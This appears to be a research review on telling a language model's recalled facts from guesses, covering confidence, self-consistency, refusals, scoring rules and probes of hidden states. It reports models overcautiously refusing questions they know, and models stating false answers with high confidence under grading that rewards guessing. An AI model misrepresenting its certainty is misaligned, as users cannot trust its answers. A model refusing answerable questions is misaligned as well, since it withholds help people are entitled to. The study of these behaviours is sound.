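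For now, a model's failure to build on what people knew in 1911 would show little, because these models are weak even on subjects they have read about. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When models were scored by the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers, the base version of Talkie chose correctly on 44.0% of questions about knowledge and inference, against 34.1% for its web-trained twin. But when the models had to write their own answers, the two versions of Talkie scored only 20% and 23% on knowledge questions, while several leading commercial models scored over 90%.

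*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at the test. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1900. In Luo and colleagues' event test, a version trained to answer questions had strict successes on only 5.6% of the events before its cutoff. Larger models should make the test fairer, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022.

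## What the model's confidence and refusals show

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, repeat the question, or notice when it declines to answer, while few people can search its training text and fewer still can train a model on old books. Stated confidence, consistency and refusals often reveal a guess when the model has nothing to base it on. They are much less useful when the model guesses from an association, because it may then be as confident in the guess as in a fact it has stored.

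### Three signals that need no access to the model

Stated confidence is the model's own rating of its answer, such as 4 out of 5. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, so a model that names the same town in eight samples out of ten has a self-consistency of 80%. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

If a model has stored someone's birthday, one date gets most of the probability and comes up nearly every time. If it hasn't, and nothing in the question favours any date, the probability spreads over all 365, so repeated answers should differ. A model that has learned to report this uncertainty should also give its answer a low confidence rating or decline to answer.

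Self-consistency and abstention can give conflicting signals. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Its low self-consistency correctly indicated that it was guessing, but it didn't abstain.

How often a model abstains also depends on its readiness to decline, as well as on its knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama gave made-up descriptions of 30.0% of the subjects and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Three other models declined about half the questions or more, which avoids errors but makes a model less useful.

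### Why models make up facts they haven't seen

In its September 2025 paper on hallucinations, OpenAI argues that ordinary training leads models to make up some facts even if the training text has no errors. It compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Any language model can be used to classify statements by accepting those it gives a probability above some cutoff and rejecting the rest.

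Suppose we test this classifier on a mixture of statements. Half are true and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and chosen at random from all plausible false statements. If the classifier gets a share c of them wrong, the share of false statements among those the model produces is at least

2c − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and the cutoff is 1/E. δ is the gap between the model's total probability for statements above the cutoff and their share of the source.

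The formula holds because each kind of classification mistake implies that the model produces errors:

- Accepting false statements: If the classifier accepts 10% of the false statements, each of them has a probability above 1/E. Together they have a probability of more than 10%, so the model produces them more than 10% of the time.
- Rejecting true statements: Suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of the source. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to statements below the cutoff. The true ones can account for at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each gets at most 1/E. The rest goes to false statements.

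In this example, c is 20%, the average of 10% and 30%, and the model's rate of false statements is at least 40% minus V/E.

A birthday that the model never saw has one true date and 364 false ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, and c is 1/2. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, about the same as for a random guess.

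A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but δ would be large because the training text rarely contains that answer. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the text. OpenAI therefore considers hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise answered "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

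### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text, OpenAI uses the facts that appear there exactly once. Suppose the text contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about two other people's. Two of the ten are about someone mentioned only once, so the singleton rate is 20%.

The mathematician Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. So if questions follow the same pattern as the training text, about 20% will be about birthdays that weren't in that text. A base model that doesn't abstain will get almost all of these wrong. This doesn't mean the model forgets the birthdays that appeared once.

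Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. For N statements, OpenAI proves that with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 0.20, E at 364, δ at zero and 100 million statements, this gives 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%.

The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for countries of birth, which a model can often guess from a surname. Such guesses can make the error rate much lower than the singleton rate, even if the model has stored no more of the facts.

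### How grading rewards guessing

Developers can train a base model further to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so even a wild guess at a birthday scores better on average than declining. Of ten popular tests that OpenAI examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

OpenAI proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

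p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model should then decline to guess a birthday. But if a surname suggests the right birthplace 90% of the time, the model should still guess, with an average score of 0.6.

### An experiment with invented surnames

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people to find out what happens when a model uses an association in place of missing knowledge. Each person had a first name, middle name and surname, and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and the employer's city. The researchers described 10,000 of them in training texts, using 50 sentence patterns for each person. They then trained the models to answer questions about 5,000 of these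 people, and kept the 10,000 who weren't in the training texts for testing.

A parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) controls how strongly surnames predict attributes. With probability ρ, a person gets the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, they get one at random from all the possible values. A model that has learned this rule can guess the birth city of someone it has never read about. With n equally likely cities, it will be right with probability

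ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The second term covers cases where the random choice happens to match the surname. With ρ = 0.9 and 200 cities, the result is 0.9 + 0.1/200, or 90.05%. That score would make the model look very knowledgeable about people who appeared nowhere in the training text.

Asking repeatedly can make these guesses look even better. Testers often sample answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, making likely answers even more likely. The table shows the effect this would have on a model that had learned the rule exactly, assuming 200 cities with one-token names.

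| ρ | Chance that the guess is right | Share of samples that give this guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 20.4% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 99.99% |

When surnames don't predict the city at all, the model's repeated answers vary widely, which shows that it is guessing. With ρ at only 0.2, the model would give the same city about 93% of the time and be wrong about four times in five. High self-consistency shows that one answer is more likely than the others, but not that it is likely to be right.

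### What happened to the detectors

Wang and colleagues compared the models' answers about 2,000 people from the training text with answers about people who weren't in it. They created the new people by changing the middle names of the original ones. They then tested five detectors:

- perplexity
- logit entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens
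- window entropy, which measures the same thing over short stretches of text
- an attention score, which the researchers computed from how the model relates the words of the text to each other
- a linear probe

The first three need the model's probabilities and the other two need its internal numbers, so a chatbot user can't normally apply them.

Some of the detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but their AUROC fell as ρ rose, and most of them were unreliable when it reached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers further trained SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of web text and the invented biographies. As ρ increased, the models' answers about new people also matched the city assigned to each person's surname more often, which is good evidence that the models were using the rule.

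Detection can work even when guesses are usually right. If a model gave every stored fact a probability near 1 and every guess 0.90, a cutoff of 0.95 would separate them perfectly. The lower AUROC therefore suggests that the models were too confident in their guesses, not confident enough in stored facts, or both.

The correlation can involve a question's wording instead of names. In another version, the researchers linked the wording to the attribute the question asked about. Perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without this link but became much worse at it as the researchers strengthened the link.

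### When a lucky guess counts as a hallucination

Wang and colleagues counted every answer about a person absent from the training data as a hallucination, even if it matched the rule. The detectors therefore had to distinguish people who appeared in the training data from people who didn't, rather than true answers from false ones.

This makes a large difference when ρ is high. Suppose the birth cities of the 2,000 unseen people followed the rule with ρ at 0.9. A model that guessed from surnames would get roughly 1,801 of them right and about 199 wrong. A detector that flagged all 2,000 answers would score perfectly in this experiment, even though about 90% of those answers would be true.

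Such a detector would be much worse at finding false answers. If the model answered correctly about all 2,000 known people, the detector would rank each false answer above all of their answers, but would have no way to rank it above the 1,801 lucky guesses. Its AUROC for false answers would be

(2,000 + 0.5 × 1,801) / 3,801 = 0.76

The experiment is therefore good evidence that confidence doesn't separate recall from guessing when associations are strong. It is weaker evidence that confidence poorly predicts whether an answer is right, because a model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 90% of the time is well calibrated.

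But a user may still need to know that an answer is a guess. The errors all affect people who don't fit the pattern, and nothing in the answer identifies them. The guess also becomes less accurate among people with a different mix of origins, such as the children of immigrants, while the model's confidence may stay the same.

### Refusal training and larger models

Wang and colleagues then trained the models to decline questions about unseen people by adding examples with the answer "I don't know". The names in these examples had the same distribution as those of known people, so the models couldn't decline because a name was unusual. They tested the trained models on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people.

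As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. They hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person, and almost all the lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" about people in the training text. A refusal therefore wasn't reliable evidence that a model lacked the fact either.

Learning to decline one kind of question didn't lead a model to decline other kinds. For instance, a model that had learned to say "I don't know" about the birth cities of unseen people didn't start saying it about their employers. So refusals on one subject may be a poor guide to how a model behaves on another.

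Models with about 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is "immune to model scaling", but even their largest models are tiny by present standards, so the result doesn't rule out an improvement in models hundreds of times larger.

The researchers also explain mathematically why confidence fails, using kernel regression, a simple method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones. In part of their imaginary data, a case's position predicts a yes-or-no label 99% of the time. In the rest, the labels are random, so a model can only memorise them. The researchers prove that with enough data, confidence in new cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches 0.98 in the predictable part and zero in the rest. A cutoff below 0.98 therefore accepts nearly every new case in the predictable part.

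A version that relies only on extremely similar cases memorises every known case and makes no prediction for new ones. Unseen cases are then easy to detect, but the model can't generalise. The account is also limited to very wide neural networks under idealised conditions, so it may not fully describe how a real chatbot behaves.

### Errors that models repeat

Existing models also repeat some of their errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had models answer each question once with their most likely wording and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, at sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

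The researchers then tested how well several signals distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Variation in meaning among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

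The low values in the last row follow partly from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error that never varies can't look less consistent than a right answer, and some right answers do vary, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The other two rows are more informative because the researchers didn't select the errors by those signals. The model's own judgment was usually the best of the three signals on self-consistent errors, but it was still much worse on them than on other errors.

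Asking a different model may help. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors. If most of them came from associations that are common across the web, we might expect the two models to share more of them. Agreement between models is still weak evidence that an answer wasn't guessed from a surname, since both models could easily have learned the same association.

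### Testing GPT-5 and three other models

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to look for the effect of associations on real questions. They ran each model ten times per question, measured its self-consistency and had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

They couldn't set ρ for real text, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly the names and terms in each question were associated with those in the model's most common answer. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is

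(articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one)

If 30 articles mention both and 300 mention at least one, the similarity is 0.1. The researchers divided the questions into five groups by this measure. Stated confidence and self-consistency both rose with similarity. For the two smaller models, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the researchers also tested detectors based on probabilities and internal numbers. The detectors became less accurate as similarity rose, and in the group with the highest similarity most were barely better than chance.

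In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The similarity between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. This is consistent with the model guessing by association, but doesn't prove that it did.

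Co-occurrence on Wikipedia is a poor substitute for ρ. An article that states a fact usually mentions both the subject and the answer, so a high similarity can also mean that the model had many chances to learn the fact. The averages for confidence and self-consistency include correct answers as well as errors, so some of the rise may come from well-founded confidence. The drop in the detectors' accuracy is better evidence, because the detectors had to separate right from wrong answers within each group.

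The measure can also miss a strong association. If all ten articles that mention a person also mention Sweden, but 100,000 articles mention Sweden, the similarity is only 0.0001. An obscure Lindgren who appears in no article has a similarity of zero, even though the surname makes "Sweden" an easy guess. So the study of real questions tests whether names that appear together affect confidence, but it doesn't measure the surname effect from the main experiment.

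### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test designed by the firm Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures how often models answer incorrectly when they could have declined. Models answer difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering without searching the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

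The firm defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) are 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These results come from a version with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, so the rates aren't comparable with those from 2025.

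The formula leaves out all correct answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Readers can work out how often a model's answers are wrong by using the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table gives approximate results for four models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

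| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong because it gets many more questions right. Argon's answers are the most reliable of the four, but it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest in the test. The rate also depends on a model's settings. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

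Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but the formula excludes correct answers, including lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 questions out of 100, guesses at 25 and declines the other 25. If all the guesses are wrong, its rate is 25 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 50%. If associations lead it to the right answer on 20 of the guesses, its rate is 5 out of 30, or 17%, even though it guessed just as often.

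A model told to answer only when confident can follow that instruction and still be guessing. For example, it might be 90% sure of a person's birthplace because of their surname.

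## Reading the model's internal states

A model that guesses a birthplace from a surname may be so confident that the guess can't be detected from its stated confidence or by asking the same question repeatedly. But the hidden states behind the answer contain thousands of numbers, some of which might differ between a stored fact and a guess. Researchers look for such differences with linear probes, and the detectors in the surname experiment included one.

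Probing requires access to a model's internals, which developers of the leading commercial models don't give to outsiders. Almost all the published work uses open models, most of them with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### How to build a correctness probe

To build a probe for whether an answer is right, a researcher:

1. asks the model many questions with known answers and marks each reply right or wrong;
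2. saves the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text for each reply;
3. fits the probe's weights on some of the questions;
4. chooses the best layer using other questions;
5. measures the AUROC on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Most probes use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w·h is the weighted sum of its numbers, and b is a constant. If the weighted sum is 1 and b is 0, the probe gives a 73% chance that the answer is right.

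A hidden state from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, can only help predict whether the model will answer correctly. A hidden state from the answer can also help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states at the exact answer tokens and detected errors better than existing methods did. In "Astrid Lindgren was born near the town of Vimmerby", these would be the tokens of "Vimmerby".

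### Four controls

A probe can get a high AUROC just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions in a test right and 10% of the hard ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only this difference in difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it used no information about the model's particular answers.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with answers that included written reasoning. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline that predicted correctness partly from question difficulty, but they still helped tell the right answer from the wrong one when both were for the same question.

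The probe may also just recover the model's confidence, which a tester could read more easily from the output probabilities. To check this, the tester builds a detector from the visible signals alone, then adds the hidden states and measures how much the AUROC improves.

A third control is to train the probe on another model's hidden states. If a probe on Llama's hidden states predicts Qwen's errors as well as a probe on Qwen's own, the Qwen probe is probably using properties of the question, such as how famous the subject is, rather than what Qwen in particular has stored.

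The last control is to test the probe on new kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues found that probes generalised only between tasks that needed similar skills, which is evidence against a single signal for truth. A probe that works on trivia may therefore fail on questions about law.

### The case that models know more than they say

A probe that detects a wrong answer doesn't show that the model knows the right one. Someone can be sure that Lindgren was not born in Peru without knowing where she was born. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Orgad and colleagues also found that a model may encode the correct answer while giving a wrong one.

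Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this more directly by having a probe rank many possible answers to the same question. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals gives a higher average K than any score based on its output.

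The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe mostly on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to questions the model could answer, so information about a question's difficulty was little help to the probe. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test questions.

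One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. A BMW engine is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 scored the six candidate answers. The first column gives the probability that the model produces the answer, the second the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the third the probe's estimate.

| Candidate | Producing it | Judging it "True" | Probe |
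|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probability of producing the answer orders three correctly, the model's judgment orders five correctly, and the probe orders all eight correctly, so K is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively.

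This example is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the six candidates are right, and a random order would put both on top one time in 15. The question also contains the word "Volvo", so the probe could have ranked the correct answers first by matching words. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so a user who saw only that answer and its score would probably reject it.

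However, luck can't explain the overall result. The probe gave a significantly higher average K than any visible score did for all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the samples. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models can know a fact perfectly and still almost never generate it. The encoded facts in Calderon and colleagues' study are less deeply hidden, since the model can produce them when shown the original passage.

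A high K could also come from association. If the question is about a Swedish woman's husband, the probe might rank the most Swedish-sounding name first. A tester could check for this by adding the husbands of other Swedish women to the list and seeing how often the probe ranks one of them first.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever the sample contained one would have raised it to 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe missed may have been guesses.

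A probe's reading may also change with the model's current answer, so it isn't a fixed record of what the model has stored. *Not One Belief* reports that in dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

### Stored statistics or interpolation?

In *Revealing economic facts*, Bank of England economists Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found that a model's hidden states could also give better estimates of local statistics than its text. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", then compared the number a model wrote with an estimate from a linear model fitted to the hidden state at the end of the sentence. The linear model works like a probe, except that it predicts a quantity instead of whether an answer is right.

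The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and data on 3,142 US counties. The researchers fitted the linear model on counties in some states and tested it on counties in others, so it couldn't copy from neighbouring counties in the same state. They scored both methods by how well they ranked the counties.

For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the language model's text answers were as good as the linear model's estimates or better. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model was much better. Across the county data and a set of US companies, the linear model's estimates had a rank correlation with the true figures that was 0.16 higher on average than that of the text answers, for the language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

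The population answers look like recall, because the language model's text often gave the exact figure, especially for large counties, and the model could hardly have guessed a number like 3,175,692. For the other statistics the researchers plotted, the text kept repeating a few values. The linear model's estimates varied more but didn't reproduce the exact figures either.

So the result is better evidence of interpolation than of stored statistics. Suppose the hidden state for a county reflects that it is rural, poor and in the South. The linear model can learn from other counties how these characteristics relate to overdue mortgages, then estimate the county's rate even if that rate wasn't in the language model's training data. Part of the knowledge would then come from the examples used to fit the linear model, and a few dozen were usually enough. The text answers were produced without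 such examples. The researchers also tried adding examples to the prompt, but on average this worked less well than the unfinished sentence.

Buckmann and colleagues attribute the estimates to a "generalised" understanding of the places. Such an estimate can be a reasonable inference, because income affects whether people pay their mortgages. But it would probably be wrong for a county whose main employer had just closed.

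A tester could look for stored figures by first estimating each county's rate from its income, location and population density. If the model's hidden states predicted how far each county's actual rate differs from that estimate, the model would be more likely to have stored something specific about the county.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

In a paper first released in October 2025 and published in July 2026, Cheang and colleagues dispute that probes detect truth at all. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is using stored information about the subject. That information, such as the link between Barack Obama and Chicago, can lead to a right or a wrong answer.

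To test this, they sorted the answers of two models, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion:

1. Each model completed 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA got 3,506 right.
2. The researchers ran each sentence again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier positions in the text, so the model could no longer pass information about Obama directly to the position where it produces the answer.
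3. They measured how much this changed the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
4. They took the average change for right answers as a threshold. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its change was above the threshold, and an unassociated one otherwise.

This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations for LLaMA. An unassociated hallucination might be "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has stored nothing useful.

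The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, it is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if P and Q have no possible answers in common. If blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.2 and the only other candidate is "Honolulu", the divergence is 0.28.

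Cheang and colleagues next trained detectors to separate right answers from one type of hallucination at a time. Three detectors used the model's internals, one used the answer's probability, and one used only the subject's Wikipedia page views. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Detector | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
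| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

For LLaMA, the detectors reached 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Page views alone reached 0.87, so the model's internals contributed little even to the good results.

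Refusal training had a similar limit. After LLaMA learned to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. But it declined only 28% of questions that had produced associated hallucinations, about the same share as questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for such questions only to 33%.

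Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known subjects. For subjects with the fewest page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For subjects with the most page views, the figures were 34% and 14%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 29% of errors about popular subjects, which users are likely to ask about most.

### How much the labelling builds in

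The way the researchers sorted the hallucinations partly guarantees this result. They classed a hallucination as associated if it depended heavily on the subject, as right answers tend to do. A detector that measured only this dependence would easily separate unassociated hallucinations from right answers, but would have difficulty separating associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling makes the similar flow of attention unsurprising. But they point out that they also damaged the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which they had not used for labelling. The damage strongly affected both right answers and associated hallucinations, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less. This argument is only partly convincing, because damaging the subject's hidden state removes much of the same information that blocking attention does.

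The low AUROCs are better evidence. If the hidden states contained a clear signal for truth, a probe could still detect it when the errors were selected for depending on the subject. The best probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69, so any signal it could detect was weak. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers with similar divergences, since many right answers also fall below the threshold.

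The split also doesn't separate recall from guessing. The surname is part of the subject, so blocking attention to "Astrid Lindgren" should affect the answer whether the model recalls her birthplace or guesses it from "Lindgren". If the guess is right, the method puts it in the same category as a recalled fact. The method mainly identifies answers that depend little on the subject, such as "London" after "was born in".

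### One model's states against another's

If a model's hidden states contain information about what that model has stored, they should predict its errors better than another model's states do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes used only hidden states from the question, before the model answered.

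On complete sets of questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its errors better than probes on another model's states. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Gemma's states could predict Llama's errors by predicting Gemma's. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

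On these questions, a probe of a model's own states did about 5% better than a probe of another model's states on facts, and no better in mathematics. The 5% is a share of the gap between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, so if the other probe scores 0.50, a 5% advantage means 0.525. In a version of the test that also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original three models' advantages on facts were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The probes of their own states scored about 0.50 to 0.57, so none was very useful for judging an answer.

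The selection of questions also handicaps the other model's probe. Wherever Gemma is right, Llama is wrong, so anything the probe has learned about Gemma's success leads to wrong predictions about Llama. The advantage of using a model's own hidden states is still evidence that they contain something specific to that model, because probes that used only properties of the question wouldn't be expected to work better with those states. But the size of the advantage doesn't show how much those states would help on ordinary questions.

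The probes seem to rely heavily on how familiar the model is with names and topics. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, removing what it asked, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance on the three factual sets. A probe that relies only on the familiarity of "Barack Obama" and "city" can't distinguish a question about where he was born from one about where he taught.

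Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which any capable model can represent. Whether a model knows a fact depends more on what that particular model has stored.

### What hidden states add to visible signals

Several studies from 2026 tested whether probes improve on information available without looking inside the model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined many such signals into one detector, including the question, the answer, its probability and its consistency across samples, and then added hidden states.

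The models did two cybersecurity tasks. In one, they had to give the catalogue identifier for a weakness or attack technique, and an answer counted as an error if it included an identifier that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Visible signals | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
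| Llama 3.1, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On identifiers, a probe that scored highly by itself added at most 0.004. But this task left little room for improvement, because the same made-up identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, and for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

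The multiple-choice test is more informative. Hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. When the visible signals also included Llama's full written explanation, the gain for Llama fell to 0.039. So part of the information that seemed to come from Llama's hidden states was already in its explanation.

### Ordinary, obscure and recent questions

Some probes that seem to detect ignorance may only detect dates. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cutoff, a probe can predict most errors by noticing the year in the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore added a third kind of question, about obscure facts from before the cutoff. One asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger.)

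Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 62.2% of the 143 well-known questions, 33.3% of the 153 obscure ones and 19.5% of the 488 about events after its training cutoff. Kazei compared a probe on the model's hidden states with simple classifiers that used only the question's wording, its subject area and which of the three groups it belonged to. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers overall, 3 points better on pre-cutoff questions and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. All three differences were within the variation between test runs.

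Hidden states were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe beat the classifiers by 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for a small Gemma model, but its 2.2-point gain for a small Llama model was within normal variation. Kazei explains that a model must represent its own decision to refuse but doesn't have to represent whether its answer is correct.

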